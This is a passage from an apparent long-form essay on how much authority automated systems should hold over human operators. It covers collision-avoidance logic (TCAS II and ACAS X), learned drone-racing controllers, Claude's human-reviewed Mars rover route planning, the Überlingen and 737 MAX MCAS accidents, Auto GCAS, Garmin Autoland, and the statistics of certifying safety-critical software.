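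A pilot or ship's officer would find this kind of error hard to notice. The symbol on the map moves smoothly, the display shows a small uncertainty, and the autopilot precisely follows a track that is in the wrong place. A false satellite signal can have the same effect. The best check is a source the filter has not used, such as a radar echo from a headland, because the filter has already combined its own sources into one estimate.

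### The rules in TCAS II

When a collision is less than a minute away, airliners rely on the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. These instructions are called resolution advisories. International rules require the current version, TCAS II, on aircraft with more than 19 seats. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system selects an advisory.

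TCAS II interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and extends each aircraft's path in a straight line. If the time to the closest approach and the expected miss distance both fall below set thresholds, it calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then selects the gentlest available instruction in that direction that gives enough. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft need 400 feet between them. Stopping the climb would leave too little, so the system selects a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, which is enough, rather than one at 2,500.

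TCAS is an expert system like MYCIN, and it works. Katz and colleagues cite modelling which suggests that it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 if both carry it and both crews follow its instructions.

But the simple steps need many exceptions. Designers added rules for strengthening, weakening and reversing an advisory, and a rule for withholding one when the other aircraft's track is very uncertain. Each change can interact with existing rules, as MYCIN's builders also found, so even a small change to TCAS needs extensive analysis before approval. As traffic grew denser, the system began to produce many needless alerts near busy airports. It also performs badly when people don't act as its designers assumed. Katz and colleagues count this as a factor in the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany,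 where one crew followed the controller instead of TCAS.

### A table of costs

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began supporting work on ACAS X, a successor to TCAS II, at the start of the 2010s. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) gives noisy sensors and differences in pilots' behaviour as two reasons collision avoidance is hard. The designers of ACAS X included this uncertainty in the calculation itself, whereas the designers of TCAS II had dealt with such difficulties by adding rules.

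They began by describing an encounter in as few numbers as possible. For climbs and descents they needed five: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the last advisory given, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Each combination of values is a state. The actions are the advisories the system can issue. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) counts 16, not including the message that no action is necessary.

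The designers also assigned a very large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert. In an invented example, a collision has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.01. In a certain state, the risk of collision is 0.03 without an alert and 0.002 with one. Staying silent therefore has an expected penalty of 0.03, while alerting has an expected penalty of 0.012 (0.01 for the alert plus 0.002 for the remaining risk), so the system issues the alert. If the risk without an alert were only 0.008, the system would stay silent however well the alert worked, because the penalty for the alert alone would be higher.

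The real calculation is harder because the system can stay silent now and still issue an alert a moment later. The 0.03 must therefore be the risk if it stays silent now and then makes the best choices available. The designers find such numbers by dynamic programming, which starts at the end of the encounter and works backwards. At the last step, the aircraft have either collided or missed. One step earlier, the program works out the probability of every possible next state for each current state and action, given that the other aircraft may accelerate at random and the pilot may respond late. It averages the penalties for those next states and records the action with the lowest average. It then uses these results to calculate the step before.

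The result is a large table that gives a cost for every action in every state. Computers on the ground calculate the table once, and the equipment in the aircraft only looks up values, interpolating between entries. The method depends on describing the state with few variables. Halving the grid spacing for the two vertical speeds, the height and the time would make the table about sixteen times larger.

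ACAS X also accounts for uncertainty about where the other aircraft is. TCAS II works from a single best estimate, but the tracker in ACAS X supplies several possible states with a probability for each, and the software averages the cost of each action over those states, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft will pass above and a 30% chance that it will pass below. If descending costs 0.01 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, its expected cost is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.067. If the costs of climbing are the reverse, its expected cost is 0.143. The system therefore advises a descent, despite the 30% chance that the other aircraft will pass below.

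Nobody wrote rules for some of the resulting behaviour. In a small version that Katz and colleagues use for illustration, two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same height. If there is still time, the best action is to wait until it becomes clearer which will end up higher. In the last moments before a collision, when neither a climb nor a descent would help, the best action is again to do nothing, because an alert would only add to the penalty. This is logical, but a pilot might well expect an alert just before a collision.

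Expert judgement now goes into setting the penalties. Somebody has to decide how many needless alerts are acceptable to prevent one collision, and regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations do not necessarily agree. The team spent 15 months tuning the logic, alternating between simulating encounters and adjusting it. The software still has some rules, which it applies by adding extra penalties during the lookup. One rule discourages descents near the ground. Another stops two aircraft from both climbing. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the other aircraft's equipment then adds a large penalty to every climb.

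### Is ACAS X better?

ACAS X performs better than TCAS in simulation. The usual measure is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X made these 17% to 54% less likely than TCAS did, depending on the set of encounters. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, puts the reduction at about 20% for the airliner version, and also reports fewer unnecessary alerts and fewer reversals.

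During development, crews flew 279 scripted encounters, all of which had to keep the aircraft safely apart. Airline pilots then used the system for nine months on ordinary flights across the United States. According to Katz and colleagues, the flight tests revealed problems with alerts and tracking, which the team corrected. The tests could not show that the system prevents more collisions.

The service record is also unlikely to settle the question soon. Jet airliners collide about once in 650 million flight hours and fly about 75 million hours a year, or roughly one collision every nine years. A 20% improvement would take many decades to detect. The case for ACAS X therefore depends on the simulated encounters being realistic. Their designers had good data, including nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. The standards body RTCA accepted the system in September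 2018, and EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists it alongside TCAS II among the systems that European rules call for.

A false advisory from either system sounds to the crew like any other instruction to climb or descend, and they have a few seconds to respond. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) notes that FAA guidance acknowledges such errors, including cases where an aircraft briefly tracks itself as a threat. An engineer can later trace a bad TCAS advisory to a particular rule. With ACAS X, the engineer finds that descending had a lower expected cost than climbing, and must then work out whether the tracker, the model of pilots' behaviour or the costs were at fault.

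### Learning to race

Dynamic programming becomes impractical when describing the state takes many more numbers, as it does for a drone that can roll, pitch and turn freely at high speed. A drone-racing pilot wears a headset that shows video from the drone's camera and steers through gates at speeds that can exceed 100 kilometres an hour. The pilot has no time to think, so drone racing is much closer to the skills Dreyfus had in mind than choosing antibiotics, as MYCIN did.

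*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that races without a pilot. One neural network finds the gates in the camera image, and a Kalman filter combines these detections with motion-sensor readings to estimate the drone's position. A second, small network turns the position, speed and attitude into commands. The team trained the second network by reinforcement learning, without needing a champion to explain how to take a corner. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score and adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The score rewarded progress towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view.

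Swift's engineers still had to write the simulator, choose the score and map the track. A network trained only in simulation flew poorly on a real drone, so they flew Swift round the track while external cameras recorded its exact movements. They then added the differences between the real and simulated flights to the simulator and trained the network further.

Swift then raced three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, or 15 of 25 in all. A fair coin would come up heads at least 15 times in 25 about one time in five, so the wins alone are fairly weak evidence that Swift was better. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than any human's, which is stronger evidence. It also reacted in 40 milliseconds, against about 220 for expert pilots, although its camera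 took only a quarter as many pictures per second as theirs.

Swift hit its opponent in four of its ten losses, hit a gate in another four, and was slower in the other two. A human pilot who is well ahead can slow down and avoid risks. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it flew for the fastest expected time whether it was winning or losing.

Later teams tried to do without the external cameras that Swift had needed for training. Bosello and colleagues used learning to recognise the gates and conventional optimisation to control the drone. They say the drone matched professional pilots, but a human won the head-to-head contest, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds against the drone's 5.60.

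Bahnam and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology, did better with their drone at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It had one camera, and the rules banned outside help with finding its position. Its control network sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. In training, the team had randomly varied the simulated drone's physical properties, many of them by 40% or more, so that the network would cope with a real drone that differed from the model. One of the researchers said in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that the training took something like millions of tries.

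The Delft drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its first two races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the humans who completed other heats took between 19.14 and 24.07. But the published results give no finishing time for the drone's opponent in any of its three races, and none for either side in the final. The contest tested the ability to stay in the air as well as speed. Other machines fared worse. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a drone that came third in the time trial for machines but passed only 8 of 22 gates in its race against a human.

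Nine months later a human, MinChan Kim, beat a drone from TII Racing, the team behind Bosello's work. According to the organisers' press release, ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), each had won four races when the drone hit a gate in the ninth and could not recover. The team had set the event's fastest lap by a machine. Aaesha AlShehhi, one of its researchers, said in Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره* that the drone lost because, unlike Kim, it could not carry on after a crash. She added that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from another drone could also disrupt it.

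These drones are extraordinarily good at two parts of a pilot's work, steering and position-finding. The gates fix the route in advance, so the drones have little route planning to do. Live Science reports that the Delft drone flew without a preloaded map, but Bahnam and colleagues describe a map of the gates as part of the system. The drone could not detect other aircraft, and in a race against three other machines it flew into one of them and came third.

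The Delft team gave up some reliability for speed. Its most reliable network completed about 88% of 43 flights but was considerably slower than the one that raced the humans. The team attributes most of the failures to hardware or development work. No airline could accept that failure rate, but a racing team can tolerate crashes, and this one trained its networks accordingly. The figure therefore does not show how safe a learned controller could be if its designers put safety first. Katz and colleagues are cautious about that prospect for collision avoidance, because they think deep reinforcement learning often produces brittle logic that needs careful tuning.

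An onlooker may get no warning that a learned controller is about to fail. The Delft network treats its estimated position as exact, so if the estimate is wrong, the drone flies at full speed towards a gap that isn't there. On one flight, electrical interference spoiled 75% of the camera images. The drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable picture, passed cleanly through one gate and hit the next. The engineers could reconstruct this from the recorded data, but a network has no rule or table entry that they could correct. This is one reason learned components are difficult to certify.

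### A route on Mars

Claude planned two drives for NASA's Perseverance rover in December 2025. Unlike a racing network, which does one job, Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write emails and software. Its maker, Anthropic, worked on the drives with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover.

Radio signals take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover from Earth as it moves. Human planners instead study the terrain and lay out waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send the whole plan at once. A mistake can strand a rover for good, as happened in 2009 when an earlier one, Spirit, drove into soft sand.

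Claude laid out the waypoints for the two drives. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), it analysed images taken from orbit and slope data, identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and used these to generate a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, revised it over several rounds and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

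According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers gave Claude data and guidance from their years of driving rovers before it planned the route, then reviewed the result and made changes, all of which Anthropic describes as minor. In one narrow corridor, they divided the route more finely because pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not received, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides. JPL's statement that the model created the route "without the input of human route planners" is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

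The engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions. The simulation was meant to show whether the commands would work with the rover's software and whether the route was hazardous. It could presumably reveal only hazards that appeared in its terrain data. On Mars, the rover's own navigation software chose the exact path between waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows a replay tool that draws the alternative paths the software considered, so that human drivers can see why it chose one over another.

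Perseverance successfully drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, but two successes after so much checking are weak evidence of how often Claude's unedited routes would be safe. JPL's engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time. This forecast comes from people involved in the project and was reported by the company that makes the model, and neither organisation's account compares it with measured planning times. The saving will also depend on how much checking people still do.

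A bad route from a model like this would probably look much like a good one, with correctly written commands and a sensible-looking line across the map. The engineers improved the route at the sand ripples because they had pictures the model lacked and enough time to study them, whereas an airline crew has about five seconds to respond to a resolution advisory.

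## Deciding who has the final say

Designers and regulators have to decide in advance whether a machine's instruction is binding, because a crew with five seconds to respond cannot stop to discuss it. They have four main options. The machine can advise and leave the pilot to act, as TCAS II does on most airliners. It can announce what it is about to do and go ahead unless the pilot vetoes it in time. It can act first and report afterwards, as an Airbus does when it applies full thrust near a stall. Or it can override the pilot by refusing a command or taking over the controls.

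### Grading a machine's authority

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank made finer distinctions with a ten-level scale in a 1978 report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer lists the options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, at level 9 only if its program calls for it, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

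In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers grade automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A single number does not show which of these the machine has taken over. They were more willing to automate gathering and analysing information than choosing an action, and wanted a person involved in that choice if mistakes would have serious consequences. The National Academies report that Parasuraman and Wickens helped edit had given similar advice two years earlier.

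The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a shorter scale for artificial intelligence, which EASA (2026) describes in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. Level 0 is for software that processes information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, the AI helps people gather information, analyse it or decide. At Level 2, it decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it. At Level 3, it operates with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA's guidance has covered Levels 1 and 2 since March 2024, but the guidance on Level 3 is still a draft. In the notice announcing that draft, EASA (2026) explains that at Level 3 the person may be elsewhere or not present at all.

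TCAS II is a useful system to grade on all three scales because most crews fly its advisories by hand, while some Airbus aircraft can fly them automatically. EASA wrote its levels for AI, so they apply to TCAS only by analogy.

| Scale | Pilot flies the advisory | Autopilot flies the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 4 | Level 7 |
| Gathering information | Machine | Machine |
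| Analysing it | Machine | Machine |
| Choosing an action | Machine picks one instruction | Machine picks one instruction |
| Carrying it out | Pilot | Machine, and the pilot can disconnect it |
| EASA | Level 1 | Level 2 |

The score on the ten-level scale rises from 4 to 7, although only the last of the four functions has moved from the person to the machine. The scale also leaves out how much time the person has. Flight-planning software that recommends one route scores 4 as well, but a dispatcher can spend ten minutes looking for a better route. The scale grades what the machine does and leaves out what the rules require of the person. At level 4 the machine only recommends, yet a pilot who receives a TCAS advisory must normally obey it, under a quite recent rule that followed a collision.

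### Limits that hold and limits that yield

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The software can therefore stop or resist a command that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. Engineers call this envelope protection, and Airbus and Boeing have given it different amounts of authority.

Airbus introduced fixed limits on the A320 in 1988. In normal operation, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets only the steepest angle to the airflow that the software's safety limit allows. The pilot also can't bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g. On Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, the controls grow heavier as the aircraft nears a stall or banks past about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go further.

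Airbus's approach helps most when a pilot has to make a sudden, extreme manoeuvre. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back without having to judge how close the aircraft is to stalling. This protection helped in the Hudson landing, although US investigators found that a damping feature in the same software weakened the response to the captain's last pull on the stick before the aircraft hit the water.

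Boeing's approach is based on the possibility that a pilot will need to break a limit for a reason its designers did not foresee. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and the crew recovered by pulling roughly 5 g, about twice what Boeing had designed the aircraft to take in service. The manoeuvre bent the wings and the tail lost large pieces, but the aircraft landed safely. A fixed limit might have prevented that recovery, though an Airbus engineer could fairly answer that fixed limits would probably have prevented the dive.

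Fixed limits are also only as reliable as the measurements behind them. In November 2014 a Lufthansa A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack vanes, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing, froze in the same position. The computers rejected the third vane's reading because it disagreed with the other two, although it was the only correct one. They then lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots levelled it, and they had to keep pulling on the stick until they switched off one of the units supplying the data, which made the software drop its limits. So even on an Airbus the crew could take back full control, but they had to work out how to do it in flight, with help from engineers on the ground.

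### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. They collided, killing all 71 people. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, the German accident investigators, establishes who knew what.

The Zurich controller responsible for the aircraft was working two screens alone while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was busy with a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert on his screen, and nobody had told him. The main telephone line was also out of service. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alert about the two aircraft more than two minutes before they collided, but could not get through to Zurich.

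The Zurich controller noticed the danger late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS in the two aircraft issued coordinated advisories for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's captain descended at once. The Tupolev's crew had already started down and continued. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study of the accident, their copilot pointed out that TCAS said "climb", and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down.

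The controller then repeated his order and warned the Tupolev's crew of traffic at their two o'clock, to the right, although the Boeing was coming from the left. He didn't know about the advisories, because TCAS did not send them to his screen. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 23 seconds after their advisory, but he missed the message. The Tupolev's crew could have climbed, and the controller could have withdrawn his order if he had known about the advisories, but neither had a clear rule for the situation.

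The crews' documents contradicted each other. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide to TCAS called the system a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on US guidance, which clearly put TCAS first. According to the FAA, the investigators concluded that both crews followed the procedures they had learned.

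A near-collision in Japan in January 2001 had served as a warning. A controller in Tokyo confused the flight numbers of two Japan Air Lines aircraft and told a Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS then issued an advisory to climb, but the crew kept descending while the other aircraft followed its own advisory to descend. The pilots could see each other and swerved in time, but the manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. According to the FAA, the Japanese recommendations on following advisories reached ICAO a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

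ICAO strengthened its rules in 2003. The current text, in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over. One reason for this priority, according to FlightGlobal, is that the equipment on board tracks nearby aircraft faster and more accurately than a controller's radar. Coordination is at least as important a reason, because the two TCAS units choose opposite directions and the manoeuvres can fail if one crew does something else.

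Under the rule, pilots may still disregard an advisory if they judge that following it would endanger the aircraft, and ICAO ranks warnings of a stall, windshear or nearby ground above TCAS advisories. Another regulation, the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, keeps the pilot in command responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision.

Even so, pilots often do not follow TCAS advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories using radar data from more than nine million flight hours over western and central Europe. Drozdowski and Michalski's summary for other aviation professionals, *What's Going On Up There?*, reports that crews followed only 38% of advisories and ignored or flew against 58%. The test was strict, because the standard check came eight seconds after the advisory. A pilot who takes the permitted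 five seconds to react needs about three more to reach the required descent from level flight, so a crew doing what the designers assumed could narrowly fail. After twelve seconds, many more had complied, but almost a third still had not, and the study did not examine why.

### Letting the autopilot obey

If people often carry out correct instructions badly, a designer can automate the response without changing how the instructions are chosen. Airbus (2023) describes a function, developed after Überlingen, that lets the autopilot fly the advisory while the crew monitors it and informs the controller. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* supports the case for this function with a EUROCONTROL finding that crews fail to follow more than 40% of advisories correctly. Airbus sells the function, but SESAR JU's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a European research document to which Airbus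 contributed, also argues that manual responses reduce the benefit of TCAS.

The function is standard on every A350 and A380, on A330s built since April 2012 and on the A320 family since February 2017, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. About a third of the A330s and A320-family aircraft in operation had it in September 2021. If the Tupolev had carried such a system, with its autopilot engaged, it would have climbed unless the crew intervened. The commander would then have had to intervene deliberately to obey the controller, instead of continuing a descent he had already begun.

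### The software that kept lowering the nose

The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX faced a different problem, because at first they did not know that the plane had software with the authority to lower the nose. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and these tended to push the nose up at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS so that the controls would feel like those of the older model. When one angle-of-attack vane gave a high reading, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. If the pilot used the trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS paused for five seconds and could then lower it again.

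The 737 MAX had two vanes, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On 29 October 2018 the vane it was using on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times and then gave the controls to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They flipped two switches that cut the power to the stabiliser motor, then trimmed by hand and reached their destination. The crew on the fatal flight had the same switches, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the previous crew's written report did not mention using the switches. An alert that should have warned of a disagreement between the vanes did not work on most MAX aircraft, because Boeing's software enabled it only on aircraft with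 an optional display. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the symptoms as a runaway stabiliser and respond within seconds. But MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, not continuously, while the false reading was also setting off a stall warning.

After that accident, regulators told pilots about the switches. The crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX used them on 10 March 2019, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the hand wheel for the stabiliser too hard to turn. They restored the electric power, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. US and French investigators later objected that the Ethiopian report didn't adequately cover the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust. That criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't excuse a design in which one faulty vane could set off the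 sequence.

MCAS also departed from Boeing's tradition. On older 737s, a pilot could stop the electric trim from lowering the nose by pulling back on the control column. Boeing disabled that cut-off while MCAS was active, because the software had to work while a pilot was pulling back. The redesigned version, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares the readings from both vanes and does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each high reading, and its effect is small enough that a pilot can overcome it with the column alone.

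### A takeover at the last moment

The US Air Force gave software the power to take over a fighter's controls, but only for the few seconds when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground caused 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots. Usually the pilot has fixated on a target, lost track of which way is up or fainted under high g, and so may be unable to respond to a warning.

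Auto GCAS continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision with the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. A conscious pilot can override it. In one recorded case, a student lost consciousness in a hard turn. The aircraft had already begun to pull out when the student regained consciousness and pulled harder.

This much authority is acceptable because the system takes over only at the last moment. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, and a system that pulled up whenever the aircraft neared the ground would spoil attacks and annoy pilots until they switched it off. Air Combat Command, the Air Force organisation responsible for its fighters, therefore requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, in its first save the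 system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing dive a split second before impact.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which also worked on the system, counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither organisation dates its count, so the present total may well be higher. Some of these pilots might have recovered without help, but it is hard to see what else could have saved an unconscious pilot heading for the ground. The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such deaths, but this is a developer's estimate.

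The pilot's role needs only one short rule because the system deals with one hazard and has one response to it. A pilot who is awake and has a reason to refuse may refuse, and the machine acts if nobody refuses.

### Conscious pilots, reported incapacitated

Garmin Autoland also began as a system for landing planes whose pilots were unconscious. Its designers had in mind the 1999 Learjet crash that killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others, in which the plane flew on for hours after its crew stopped responding. But when Autoland landed a King Air near Denver in December 2025, both pilots were awake and chose to leave the system on.

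Controllers had little way of knowing this at first. The automatic broadcast, quoted in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, falsely reported pilot incapacitation, then gave a runway and a landing time 19 minutes ahead. Some journalists believed it too, and the German technology site heise had to correct its article *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* after early reports that a pilot had passed out. The pilots could have contradicted the broadcast, but a pilot flying nearby recorded one of them saying that they could use only the emergency frequency. Someone else on the radio replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency.

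The crew had full authority to take over, but they could adjust very little without doing so. For example, they could not choose their own radio frequency while keeping the automatic landing.

The crew also used the system in a way its approval did not assume. The trade publication The Air Current reports that Garmin and the FAA based the safety case on the assumption that the pilots could not fly. Without Autoland, such a flight would very probably end in a crash, so the FAA could accept a less reliable system than those that land airliners in fog. That reasoning is sound for an unconscious crew but weaker for two healthy pilots, who might have landed safely by themselves. The system's approved flight manual limits its use to emergencies resulting from incapacitation. To justify using it, the operator relied on the captain's emergency authority, a justification that is hard to fault in icing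 cloud over mountains. The FAA said it was looking into the event.

No document supplied a procedure for a conscious crew. According to The Air Current, the manual omits the fact that Autoland cannot go around, meaning break off a landing and climb away for another attempt. It also includes little about how the system might fail in flight. Yet if the landing had gone wrong, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation automation, told the publication that only people, or organisations of people, can be accountable. If so, whoever holds a crew accountable for a machine has a duty to give them the information they need to supervise it.

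### Rules for sharing control

When two sources can give opposite orders, one of them must have priority, and everyone involved must know which. This priority was written into international law after the Überlingen collision, but confusion remained. EASA later issued a bulletin because some aircraft manuals could still lead crews to think they might disregard a collision-avoidance advisory if they could see the other aircraft. Crews might be looking at the wrong aircraft, especially at night. The person whose order is overridden also needs to know, which is why the German investigators recommended sending advisories automatically to controllers' screens.

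Software that can move the controls needs more than one independent measurement of what it responds to. With two sensors, it can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so the safe response is often to do nothing, as the redesigned MCAS does. With three, it can use the majority reading and keep working. But sensors of the same type can fail in the same way in the same weather, as the two frozen vanes did over Spain. Checking the vanes against a different kind of measurement, such as speed and weight, protects better than adding a fourth vane.

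Being able to switch the machine off helps only if the crew know it is acting, know which switch stops it and can still fly the aircraft afterwards. The Lion Air pilots lacked the information they needed to identify the problem, and the Ethiopian pilots found the right switches but could not turn the trim wheel. Designers need to test the whole sequence at the speeds and with the warnings of a real failure. If possible, they should let pilots take back one function at a time. For example, a conscious crew under Autoland could have cleared up the confusion in a few seconds with a working radio.

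Overrides are easiest to justify when the person has no time to act or is unable to. Auto GCAS meets that test almost perfectly, and so do limits that stop a stall in the last second or two. Choosing an airport does not meet it when a healthy pilot is on board, because the pilot usually has minutes to think and the choice depends on facts the software may not have. One important strength of Autoland is that the pilot can cancel it at any time.

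This test also shows a weakness in treating a "human in the loop" as a safeguard in itself. EASA tells regulators that having one is not enough, and suggests asking whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions. The pilots of the King Air had the legal authority to take over until touchdown. If another aircraft had strayed onto the runway, they would have had to know that Autoland could not go around, and cancel it in time to fly the go-around themselves.

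## Showing that the machine is safe enough

The FAA certified Garmin Autoland in 2020, five years before the system first landed an aircraft in a real emergency. Regulators usually have to decide before a new machine has an accident record, because it can only build one once it is allowed to carry people. They therefore set how rare a dangerous failure must be and ask the manufacturer for reasons to believe the machine will meet that standard.

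### One failure in a billion hours

For airliners, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) limits how often a failure may happen according to its consequences. A major failure, which significantly cuts safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. For a hazardous failure, which could kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit is about once in 10 million hours. For a catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft, it is about once in a billion hours.

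The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the target for each failure comes from a goal for the whole aircraft, whose systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. Because the figure of 100 is assumed, the target is more a convention than a measurement, but it is very demanding. A failure at exactly this rate would happen about once in 13 years across all the world's jet airliners.

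Suppose a manufacturer tries to prove by test flying that its system meets the target. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophic failure in any one hour. If the hours are independent, the probability of flying *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. A long run without failures is evidence of a low *p*, because a worse system would probably have failed by then. The usual standard is 95% confidence, so a system failing at the rate *p* must have only a 5% chance of getting through the test. Setting e^(−*np*) = 0.05 gives *np* = −ln 0.05, or about 3. The test must therefore last about 3/*p* hours without a failure, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

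For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the test must last three billion hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need about 3,400 years to complete it, and the world's whole jet fleet would need 40 years. If the system failed once during the test, it would have to run for about 4.7 billion hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a study by Butler and Finelli for NASA, examines two ways round this problem. The first is to try to predict the final version's reliability from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first bug removed and the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion risk of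 failure on a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other programs, the testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. This would help greatly if the versions failed independently, but different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates. The computer scientist Bev Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

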